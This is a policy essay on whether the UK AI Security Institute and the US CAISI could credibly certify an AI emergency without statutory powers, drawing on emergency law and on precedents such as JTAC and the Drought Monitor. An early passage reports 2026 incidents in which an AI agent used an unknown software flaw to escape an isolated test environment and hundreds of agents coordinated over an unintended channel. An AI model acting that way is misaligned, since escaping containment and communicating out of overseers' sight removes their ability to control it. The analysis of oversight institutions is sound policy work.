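# Could AI Safety Institutes Certify an AI Emergency Without Statutory Powers?

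## What certifying an AI emergency means, and what the two institutes are

Certifying an AI emergency means that an expert body formally states that an AI system or a jump in AI capability meets set conditions for an emergency. Neither British nor American emergency law gives any body that job. The obvious candidates are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government teams that test the most capable AI models, often before their public release. Both exist by executive decision, and no act of Parliament or Congress defines their powers. They cannot make a company hand over a model, and the politicians they answer to can change their purpose. It is an open question whether anyone would have good reason to believe a certificate from either institute, and whether it would come in time.

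Certifying an AI emergency became a practical question in 2026. That year Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, models much better than their predecessors at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The US government had had more than a year of warning but was still largely unprepared, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The White House formed a task force within days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. That summer, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little human involvement) did things their operators had not intended, as Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). One agent used a previously unknown software flaw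 to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through a channel nobody had meant them to have.

Narayan did not call any of this an emergency. All the incidents began in test or development environments, some with safeguards deliberately lowered, and the minister judged that standard security measures and monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. But in the same statement Narayan warned that AI advancing faster than the means to control it could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security, without naming anyone to decide when that point had come. The AI Security Institute has since raised the subject with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter of 29 November 2026. In early December, *Is Burnham ready for the rise of AI?*, from the London-based think tank the Institute for Government,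 discussed how a prime minister can prepare for the next AI shock.

### Certifying, declaring and responding

Discussions of emergencies tend to conflate certification, declaration and response. A certification is a finding by experts, and it has no legal effect unless a law or policy gives it one. A declaration is the political or legal act by which a minister or president activates emergency powers. The response is whatever the government then does, with or without those powers.

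The United States declared a national emergency after the September 2001 attacks without any expert body certifying one. On 14 September President George W. Bush proclaimed that the emergency had existed since 11 September and listed the statutes he intended to use, most of them on the armed forces. No certificate was needed, because the whole country had seen the attacks. By contrast, the first evidence of an AI emergency might be test results on an unreleased model or logs from inside a company. Ministers could not interpret this evidence for themselves, and the public might never see it, so a certificate would give both an expert judgment to rely on.

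Governments also respond to emergencies without declaring them. Narayan's statement lists £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government capability for responding to incidents with AI agents, along with new security advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. None of this required emergency powers. A minister could accept a certificate in full and still not declare an emergency, because emergency powers are blunt and ordinary powers might be enough. So it would be a mistake to judge a certificate only by whether a declaration follows.

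### What the emergency statutes ask for

In the UK, ministers decide whether there is an emergency. Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of money, energy, communications, transport or health services, and the event may take place abroad. The monarch makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, but the prime minister, a Secretary of State or the Treasury commissioners can make them if waiting for an Order would cause serious delay. Whoever makes them must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, that new provision is necessary to deal with it, and that the need is urgent. Section 21, *Conditions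 for making emergency regulations*, still set out these conditions in July 2026. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could, including banning specified activities and requisitioning property. They lapse after 30 days, or sooner if both Houses don't approve them within seven days of a minister laying them before Parliament. The minister needs no expert finding and has to consult only the devolved governments, and can skip this consultation if time is short.

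American law requires less. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, in the US Code's *Title 50*, the president alone declares a national emergency. The Act does not define an emergency, set conditions that the facts must meet, or require the president to obtain an expert's view at any stage. It imposes only formal requirements. The president must send the proclamation to Congress at once and publish it in the Federal Register. Because the Act only makes available powers that Congress has placed in other statutes, the president must also name the provisions under which the government will act. The emergency ends when the president proclaims its end, when Congress enacts a joint resolution ending it, or on its anniversary if the president has not given notice that it continues. Each House must also meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. The Congressional Research Service's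 *National Emergency Powers* notes that disputes over the use of such powers can go to court.

The British test has a factual part, and the words "about to occur" let ministers act before any harm. A certificate stating that a model can now disable a power grid, for example, and that its developer has lost control of it would bear directly on that part. It would bear much less on necessity and urgency, which depend on what existing law already allows, and people who test AI models have no special knowledge of that. The American statute has no factual test, so a certificate could work only by persuading the president, or later by giving Congress and the courts something to judge the president's decision against.

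The British government can also use emergency powers under laws other than the Civil Contingencies Act. According to the Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*, it could have used that Act during the Covid pandemic but chose the Public Health Act 1984 and a new Coronavirus Act instead. An institute might therefore word a certificate to match one statute when the government intends to act under another.

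### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of the AI summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It was the first body of its kind and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, it is the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security research, with technical staff from leading companies and universities.

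Most of the institute's ordinary work is building and running tests. Its researchers study whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks, misuse science or commit other crimes, and whether a model could act harmfully without meaningful human oversight. When the institute wrote its research agenda, it had more than 80 automated cyber tests and a set of 50 tasks that test separate parts of an AI system's ability to copy itself across the internet. Automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so cyber specialists also work with a model by hand to see the most they can get it to do. The institute tests models before and after release, tells developers about weaknesses it finds, and briefs the rest of the UK government, the US government and national security partners. It also publishes some results. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber task that leading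 models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

This is close to the work a certifier would need to do, but it is research and advice. The agenda lists three ways the institute intends to have an effect: informing policymakers, developing shared protocols with other countries, and acting as an independent technical partner to the companies. It does not list formal public warning.

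The institute's place in government changed in July 2026. It had been part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but Burnham has since redistributed that department's functions. *Machinery of Government changes*, the fact sheet of 22 July, assigns responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The fact sheet says only that it "will move", but later events suggest that the move has happened. The Cabinet Office issued Narayan's September statement, and on 23 September it published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), announcing a new role for Leung, who had until then been both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. As of December 2026, the institute's parent is therefore the Cabinet Office, and the institute's website is out of date in still naming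 the former department.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American body also dates from November 2023, when the Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that officials said the change reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though it did most of its work under the earlier name. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

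CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It has agreements with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and in 2026 it added new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The centre also compares Chinese models with American ones and writes guidance. One current draft, open for comment until February 2027, covers how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. NIST has also announced practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. CAISI's remit is wider and more commercial than AISI's. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a slide presentation from March, lists five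 focus areas, of which two concern the spread of American AI at home and abroad, one competition with China, and two security.

The centre is still formally a Commerce Department body, but who runs it is less clear. It has no permanent director, and the head of NIST is filling in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to the same report, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

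The centre's budget appears as $10 million in some sources and $15 million in others, depending on whether they count a loan. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. IFP gets $15 million by adding one year's share of a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which the centre could spend over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Fiscal year 2026 and the loan period both ended in September, so $10 million is the safer figure for December. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, also gives $10 million.

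The same report puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. Even counting the loan, CAISI would have had about a fifth of what AISI has. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for fewer than thirty people and leaves nothing for computing. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of the work the administration has assigned it, and $84 million to do all of it. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, but drew up that request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out.

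Several members of Congress want to give the centre a statutory footing, meaning an act that sets out its existence, duties and powers. No statute establishes it yet. In June, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would do so. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously a week later. It would authorise $20 million a year, which Obernolte called insufficient. A broader House bill on AI would authorise $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CAISI already has an annual appropriation, but this funds the centre without defining its powers.

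### What a body without a statute can and cannot do

A non-statutory body is one that was not created by an Act of Parliament and does not get its authority from one. It can employ experts, advise ministers, test models by agreement and publish what it finds, and neither emergency statute would stop it from announcing that it believes an emergency exists. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or pause a training run, or fine one that refuses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI relies on the goodwill of the leading developers and that only legislation could change this. Because AISI has no statute, no law obliges it to issue a warning or protects it if the warning is unwelcome, and ministers can move or rename it without a vote in Parliament.

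AISI could acquire hard powers quickly through emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, which may give functions to any person they specify, including the power to issue directions and orders. Ministers could presumably use such regulations to let AISI's head demand access to a model or its records. But they could do so only after deciding that an emergency existed or was about to occur, and a certifier needs that access earlier, to inform their decision.

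### Four conditions of a credible certificate

To be trustworthy and useful, a certificate must come from a body that can see the evidence. Much of the evidence about AI is private, including unreleased models that companies use internally and records of what those models did. Both institutes now see what the companies agree to show them.

The body must also be able to interpret what it sees. A high score on a test of hacking skill does not by itself show that "this model threatens serious damage to human welfare". That conclusion requires a further argument about who could use the model, against what defences, and how it behaves when nobody is testing it. Somebody also has to set the threshold in advance, because without one a certificate is just an expert opinion.

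The certifying body must be free to decide what it reports and when, even if the finding embarrasses the government that funds it or the company that supplied the model. A minister can do as much harm by delaying a certificate for a month as by rewriting it.

Finally, somebody with the power to act must heed the certificate, which means they must consider and answer it but need not obey it. A prime minister who reads the finding, asks for a second opinion and decides within days against using emergency powers has still heeded it.

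Money and skill cannot make up for a missing condition. An institute with excellent tests but no access to the model in question has nothing to certify, and a well-informed institute that must clear its statements with a minister may certify too late. These failures are hard to tell apart from outside because most of them result in no warning. If AISI or CAISI issues no warning, that could mean there is no emergency, or that the institute did not see the model, misread the results or could not speak. A government that took its certifier's silence as reassurance could be worse informed than one that knew it had no certifier.

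## The case for making the institutes the official source of emergency warnings

The main argument for giving AISI and CAISI the job of issuing official emergency warnings is that no other part of government could do it. To interpret test results or a company's logs, a government needs people who test AI models for a living, tests they trust, and a working relationship with the company that built the model. Both institutes already have these, and any other body would have to acquire them while the models kept improving.

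CAISI is small, but many people think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting models to do what people intend. Interpreting test scores takes this kind of expertise, and a minister's office could not do it over a weekend. As IFP explains, a model's performance depends on the software that testers build around it, so testers have to experiment to find the model's real limits. They also have to go through hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check, for example, whether it failed only because a question was faulty.

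The institutes also already work with AI developers. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic of their work with the two institutes. Both companies reported that this work had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Egan and colleagues add that testing the best models before release gives an institute early notice of what many more people will be able to do, because cheaper, foreign and freely downloadable models usually acquire the same abilities soon afterwards.

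The Department of Energy and other agencies have the expertise on nuclear and biological weapons, and CAISI has to borrow it, so the claim that nobody else has the expertise is too strong for weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* credits CAISI with a base of expertise but argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth to do everything the administration wants. The claim is stronger in Britain, where AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI.

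### An office to raise the alarm

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) made an early version of the case. It defined emergency preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for AI threats to national security that leave little time to act, and examined three scenarios. In the first, a company uses AI to speed up its own AI research until it loses control of the system. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model. In the third, a company releases a model for anyone to download, and users bypass its safeguards to develop biological weapons.

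For each scenario, Wasil and colleagues asked how the government would find out, how the news would reach someone senior, and what that person could then do. The second question matters most for a certifier. A junior official might learn that a model has become very good at AI research and not know whom to tell. Or the official might tell a superior who does not see why faster research is a security threat and dismisses the warning.

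As a remedy, they proposed an AI emergency preparedness office, modelled on the White House office for pandemics. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, stay in regular contact with developers, write response plans and alert the president in an emergency. They also recommended regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline, inspectors based inside the companies, and drills. They did not propose that the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) become this office. They described the institute as one of several ways to detect a threat, and a limited one because companies could choose what access to give it.

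### The CAISI+ proposal

The most detailed plan for putting the warning role inside the institute is *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow. It proposes turning CAISI into a much larger "CAISI+", still within the Commerce Department, with separate directorates for testing, emergency response and research.

Congress would designate the director by statute as principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security decisions. If intelligence indicated an imminent or critical risk, the director could put an assessment in the President's Daily Brief, the president's daily classified summary. The director would also have a direct line to the national security adviser. For urgent threats, the director could call an emergency session of the NSC's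 Principals Committee (cabinet members and other agency heads) or Deputies Committee (their deputies). The director could also issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through NSC emergency channels like those for terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

The power to call a meeting is probably the most valuable of these. A president can skip a paragraph in a briefing, but officials who have to attend an emergency session will find it harder to avoid responding. AISI had something similar informally while Jade Leung was also advising the prime minister, but this depended on one person holding two jobs.

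CAISI+ would cost an estimated $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, while CAISI's actual budget is about $10 million. CAISI+ would employ 80 to 150 technical staff. At IFP's rate of about $350,000 each, their pay and overheads would total between $28 million and $53 million, less than half of the annual budget.

One of these is secure computing. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. The memo therefore calls for a facility that is cut off from outside networks and can withstand attacks by foreign states. The facility could be small, since the memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 200,000 in an xAI cluster. Without it, CAISI+ could not safely hold the weights and would have to forgo the tests that need them.

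The memo also provides for outside checks. Congress would authorise the centre for five years at first. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review it after three years, and the National Academies would assess the quality of its science. CAISI+ was meant to be fully operational by early 2027, but as of December 2026 CAISI has neither the money nor the statute.

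### A lead agency and its budget

Egan and colleagues want the government to designate CAISI as its interagency lead for AI risks. CAISI would be the central source of technical knowledge for other agencies, which would keep their own specialists. The House Science Committee (2026) already describes CAISI as "a hub for AI technical expertise", though that role gives it no authority over anyone. Egan and colleagues estimate the cost at $59.2 million a year.

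IFP's higher estimate of $84 million includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. Most of the rest is for support staff, contractors and computing. IFP notes that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the US spent the same share of its government budget on it as the UK spends on its equivalent.

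These estimates cover different work, and only the CAISI+ estimate is for a body with a formal warning role. IFP costed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives CAISI, and its budget has no heading for issuing emergency warnings. Congress could give CAISI the full $84 million and get much better evidence, but it would still have no body to certify an emergency.

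The administration has since given the leading role to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force it launched in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may allow the industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards. CAISI could still supply the task force with evidence, but it is not the interagency lead that Egan and colleagues envisaged.

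### What the proposals leave open

Most of these proposals describe a warning rather than a certificate, because they do not set the conditions for an emergency. The CAISI+ director would act on "imminent or critical risks", but the Federation of American Scientists memo does not define these words or state how strong the evidence must be. Without a defined threshold, nobody could show that a director who stayed silent before a disaster should have acted, and a sceptical president could call any warning one official's opinion. Wasil and colleagues came closer by suggesting "red-lines" or "triggers" that would activate response plans, but they did not work out what these should be.

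The CAISI+ warnings would also go mainly through classified channels. Secrecy makes sense for details that could help an attacker, but it means a president could ignore a warning without the public knowing there had been one. Congress would get a report on the centre's risk assessments only once a year.

The memo proposes only a study of compulsory powers. The White House would examine whether existing laws are enough for an AI emergency, including the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It would also consider whether the government needs the power to demand information about incidents, require access to models for testing, or oversee large-scale computing. The administration would then tell Congress what new powers might be necessary. Until Congress acted, CAISI+ would have to agree emergency access with each company in advance, because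 its director could summon half the cabinet but could not force a company to hand over a model.

Egan and colleagues are also cautious about compulsion. They want the White House to plan for mandatory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. As a reason for concern, they note that lawyers reportedly advised one developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because the results might expose it to lawsuits or regulation.

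Making the CAISI+ director principal adviser would require an act of Congress. Presidents decide how the NSC's committees work, so a president could grant much of the same access without legislation, but could also revoke it at any time. The most ambitious version of the case is therefore partly an argument for a statute.

### Does expertise settle who should certify?

The institutes' expertise is a good reason for them to supply the evidence, but it is not enough to show that they should also certify an emergency. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model can break into the software that runs water treatment plants. Whether this is an emergency depends on how many plants use the software, whether anyone hostile can get hold of the model, and how quickly engineers can fix the flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the intelligence services and the software's maker are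 more likely to know these things than CAISI is. Certifying an emergency also requires a judgment about how much risk the public should have to bear, and being good at testing models does not qualify anyone to make it.

An earlier memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, divides the work along these lines. "Finders", including the AI Safety Institute and the companies, would report dangerous capabilities to a coordinating office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. The office, which would cost about $8 million a year, would pass each report to an agency able to act on it. In the memo's example, a company discovers that its model can find and exploit security flaws by itself. The coordinator passes the report to CISA, which checks the danger against real systems and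 arranges for infrastructure operators to use the model to find flaws they need to fix. The president and the NSC would take over only in very severe cases, such as a threat of hundreds or thousands of deaths.

Egan and colleagues want CAISI in the lead, but even they would have a working group run by the White House science office and the NSC write the plans for when and how to escalate, informed by CAISI's tests. Recent bills in Congress also separate technical work from the decision to stop a system. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set rules for developers but have the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt systems. A bipartisan bill described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

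Supporters of a single body can reply that dividing the work slows the warning. Every extra office has to understand the evidence and decide whether to pass it on, and any of them may get it wrong. Wasil and colleagues warn that the government may have only days or weeks to respond. In their loss-of-control scenario, an AI system goes from research assistant to far beyond the best human scientists in a few days to a few months. A director who understands the test results and can take them straight to the president avoids several possible delays.

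The reply is persuasive, but the events of 2026 suggest that slow communication was not the only problem. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI's head had reportedly received a technical briefing, and the centre seems to have run its own tests days earlier. Transformer reports that these tests apparently had little influence on the outcome, which came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The right to call a meeting might have given CAISI a better hearing, but the others could still have weighed the evidence against commercial and political interests.

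Dividing the work beforehand would also avoid much of the delay. The NSC in Washington, or the Cabinet Office in London, could set the conditions for an emergency with help from the intelligence services and the agencies that protect infrastructure. The institute would then only need to check whether those conditions were met, and could certify an emergency as soon as it had the results. This would work only for foreseen dangers. For others, a direct line to the president or prime minister would still be worth having, even if the institute could use it only to give an expert warning.

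## The case that a finding can carry weight without a statute

Under the CAISI+ plan, the director's authority would come from an act of Congress. An expert body can also gain authority without one, if it does its work well for long enough that people rely on it and other organisations refer to its findings in their own rules. On this view, AISI and CAISI could credibly certify an emergency even though they cannot force anyone to act.

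Two think tanks make parts of this argument for AI. Chatham House considers national AI safety institutes strong candidates to be trusted public authorities on AI. The institutes already run tests together, and their agreements with developers give them access that other institutions lack. Chatham House wants governments to give them formal roles in a crisis and to place their staff close to political decision-makers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) says AISI is respected for its technical expertise, and compares it with NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, neither of which is a regulator.

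Both think tanks want the institutes to have some legal backing. The Tony Blair Institute wants Parliament to make AISI independent by statute, and Chatham House wants governments to prepare emergency powers that activate automatically under conditions set in advance. The stronger claim, that an institute could certify an emergency with no statute at all, is inferred from bodies that assess terrorism, drought and recessions, none of which can order anyone to act on their findings.

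### The terrorism threat level

The nearest British parallel is the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which sets the national terrorism threat level. The government created it in 2003 and staffed it from the intelligence agencies, the police and several departments. Priti Patel (2021), then home secretary, told Parliament that JTAC sets the level independently of ministers and reviews it constantly, with a formal review every six months. Ministers learn of the decision once JTAC has made it, according to the UK Government's *Threat Levels* (2006).

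*Current terrorism threat level*, published by the police advice service ProtectUK, describes the five threat levels used by the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC). JTAC judges an attack to be highly unlikely at "low", possible but not likely at "moderate", likely at "substantial", highly likely at "severe", and highly likely in the near future at "critical".

JTAC chooses a level by considering the available intelligence, terrorists' capabilities and intentions, and how soon they might act. It publishes no formula for combining these factors. On 30 April 2026, the day after a stabbing in Golders Green in north London, it raised the level from substantial to severe. The UK Government's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026) explained that the threat had been rising for some time and that the stabbing was only part of the reason.

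The effect of a change in the threat level depends on rules set by other organisations. In September 2017, when the level rose to critical, NHS England (2017) told every NHS organisation that a longstanding protocol now required it to alert its staff and review staffing and security. Security staff in government and some infrastructure industries set their own "response levels", for which the threat level is one of several considerations, including how vulnerable a site is. ProtectUK's *Threat and Response Levels* assigns the same response, "heightened", to both substantial and severe, so the rise in April 2026 did not by itself call for a higher one. Police did advise businesses to review their security plans (ProtectUK, 2026). The government also announced another £25 million to protect Jewish communities, but it linked the money to the stabbing and a series of arson attacks.

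JTAC has no statute of its own, but it is part of MI5, which has one. The *Security Service Act 1989* puts a director-general in control of MI5's operations and requires them to ensure that MI5 does nothing to further the interests of a political party. The director-general may also report to the prime minister at any time. The Cabinet Office booklet *National Intelligence Machinery* states that JTAC's head answers directly to the director-general. It also describes the acts of Parliament under which the intelligence agencies carry out surveillance and intercept communications. Statutes therefore protect the agency JTAC belongs to and help to supply its evidence. AISI sits in an ordinary government department and has no comparable parent agency.

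JTAC is good evidence that a body can build authority through established practice, though poor evidence that it can do without statutes. It worked for three years before the government began publishing the national threat level in August 2006. It then assessed only international terrorism, but now sets the levels for every kind of terrorism. In 2017 the government created a similar team for threats from hostile states. Statewatch's *UK JSTAT existence of secret body confirmed no meaningful details provided* quotes a Home Office statement that describes both as "independent assessment bodies" that report to a board of senior officials. Ministers have said so often that JTAC decides for itself that any minister who overruled it would have to explain why.

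### The drought map and the rule that refers to it

The U.S. Drought Monitor, a map that began in 1999, shows how a finding can gain legal effect even though its authors have no legal power. It is a joint product of the National Drought Mitigation Center at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, the Department of Agriculture and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. NASA joined in early 2026. Seven of the map's eleven authors worked at federal agencies, according to a list in the university's IANR News (2026).

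The U.S. Drought Monitor publishes a map every Thursday. It marks abnormally dry areas as D0 and has four classes of drought: moderate (D1), severe (D2), extreme (D3) and exceptional (D4). The authors take turns drawing it, usually for two weeks at a time, using data on rainfall, rivers, reservoirs, soil and vegetation, along with reports from more than 450 local experts. The Monitor's *What is the USDM?* explains that the author has to make sense of conflicting data and that the map is not the output of a statistical model. Nobody revises a map after it is published.

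The Farm Service Agency's *Disaster Designation Process* (2012), an Agriculture Department regulation, ties disaster status to those classes. A county qualifies if any part of it has been in D2 for at least eight consecutive weeks of the growing season, or in D3 or higher at any time during that season. It then "will be designated a disaster area by the Secretary" (text from FindLaw, a legal reference site), and its farmers can apply for emergency loans. The agency's *2024 Secretarial Drought Designations* (2025) lists 1,217 counties designated for drought for that year and another 621 eligible as neighbours. Other programmes use the map too, and the Colorado Climate Center's *US Drought Monitor 101* (2026) puts the federal relief that depends on it at billions of dollars.

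The legal force comes entirely from the department's powers. Congress had already authorised the secretary to make emergency loans in disaster areas. The department then wrote a rule that names the map and commits the secretary to designate a county whenever the map shows a set value. The people who draw the map gained no powers or duties.

The department had two reasons for doing this, and both would apply to AI. The first was to speed up designations. Before 2012, a designation needed a request from a state governor or tribal council and then passed through county, state and national offices. For severe drought, only the secretary or a delegate now has to act. The second was to reduce outside pressure. When a commenter on the draft rule complained that people could use undue influence to get a county board to request a designation, the agency replied that drought designations would rely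 on published reports. A minister who had promised in advance to act on a certificate would likewise be harder to lobby, though lobbyists might turn to the institute instead.

The rule is not fully automatic. The Farm Service Agency calls it "nearly automatic" because officials still have to identify the counties and prepare the notice. In 2026 the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, was still approving designations in batches, including a batch of 13 counties reported in the Nebraska Examiner's *86 Nebraska counties facing drought approved for USDA emergency loan assistance* (2026). The regulation also lets the agency's head reverse or modify any determination made under it.

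It also helps that a mistaken drought finding does little harm. Several commenters objected that a whole county could qualify because a small corner of it was dry. The agency accepted this, since farmers usually have to prove their own losses before they get any money. A mistaken AI certificate could do much more harm if it led a government to shut down a model that hospitals and banks were using, so no sensible government would make a shutdown automatic.

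The government could safely make smaller steps automatic. The Cabinet Office could adopt a policy that ministers meet within a day of receiving a certificate from AISI and publish their answer within a week. Regulators of banks and power companies could require firms to take set precautions, much as the NHS protocol does for terrorism. Many such rules would need no new act of Parliament. Emergency regulations could not be made automatic this way, because the Civil Contingencies Act requires the minister to be satisfied that its conditions hold, and a policy cannot make that judgment for the minister. A certificate could still make the minister consider the question, and could supply some of the evidence. However, the government could drop such a policy as easily as it adopted it.

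### Recession dates

The third precedent is the least connected to government. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is a private research organisation, and its Business Cycle Dating Committee decides when American recessions begin and end. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* calls the committee the "generally recognized arbiter" of these dates. The committee's standing rests on a chronology that goes back to 1854, which any economist can compare with the published statistics.

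The committee is also slow. The delays below follow from the dates in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements*.

| Turning point | Announced | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Recession begins, December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 months |
| Recession ends, June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | 15 months |
| Recession begins, February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 months |
| Recession ends, April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | 15 months |

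American recessions since 1945 have lasted 10.3 months on average, according to NBER, so the delay in 2008 was longer than a typical recession. In 2020 the committee announced the start of a recession much more quickly, but by then the recession was already over.

These delays do the committee little harm, because economists mostly use its dates to study the past, and waiting for fuller data makes an embarrassing correction less likely. An AI certifier could not work this way. Wasil and colleagues thought a government might have only days or weeks to respond, so a certificate issued after four months would be useful mainly to a later inquiry. The precedent shows that a private body can settle a politically sensitive question for a whole country, but not that it can do so quickly enough for an emergency.

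### How the AI institutes compare

Four features help to explain why people accept these findings, though none of the three bodies has all of them in full.

| Body | Published criteria | Regular schedule | Record that outsiders can check | Rule elsewhere that refers to the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTAC | Five levels and the factors behind them | Formal review every six months | Past levels are public, the intelligence is secret | NHS protocol, security response levels |
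| Drought Monitor | Five classes, D0 to D4 | Every Thursday | Past maps and much of the data | Agriculture Department's disaster rule |
| NBER committee | A definition of recession | None | Dates since 1854 and public statistics | Standing does not depend on one |
| AISI and CAISI | None for an emergency | None for warnings | Published test results, but no past emergency calls | None for a certificate |

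The institutes could supply some of what is missing without asking a legislature. AISI, for instance, could publish a scale of AI danger with defined levels and announce the current level every three months. JTAC and the Drought Monitor both report even when little is wrong. The Drought Monitor publishes a map even in a quiet week, so readers know that someone has checked. If AISI did the same, its silence would no longer be ambiguous, because a missed announcement would be a sign of trouble. A one-off warning, such as AISI's letter to the prime minister in November 2026, cannot give silence a clear meaning.

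A regular scale would also start to give the institutes a track record. An AI emergency may happen only once or never, so they cannot rely on a series of emergencies to show that their judgment is good. They could instead make smaller predictions that outsiders can check, such as how soon freely downloadable models will match the hacking ability of today's best models. A good record on such questions would give a minister some reason to trust the institute on a bigger one, though an imperfect reason, because predicting a test score is easier than judging how much damage a model will do.

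Agreement on the criteria is harder to get. AISI could write its own definition of an emergency, but it would carry little weight until the people who must act on it accepted it. Other agencies may think that defining an emergency is their job. Chatham House acknowledges that politicians would have to settle competing claims between national institutions and make sure that the institutes had political legitimacy and secure funding. An institute cannot do this itself, however well it tests models.

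The analogy is weakest on evidence. Chatham House points out that AI developers control most of the information about what their systems can do, how they behave and when they fail. By comparison, farmers do not control the rain gauges, and the intelligence agencies do not ask terrorist suspects for permission to watch them. If a developer disputed a certificate about an unreleased model, independent experts could check the finding only if the developer gave them access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, AISI's open-source software for testing models. This would help a little, because a second institute could repeat AISI's test with the same tools, but it too would need access to the model.

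### Does staying outside regulation win cooperation?

Supporters of the institutes' present status argue that companies share more with a body that cannot punish them. The Tony Blair Institute holds that AISI should not become a regulator, because this would undermine its trusted position and productive relationship with industry. Egan and colleagues mention legal advice against government tests, which is some evidence that developers think this way.

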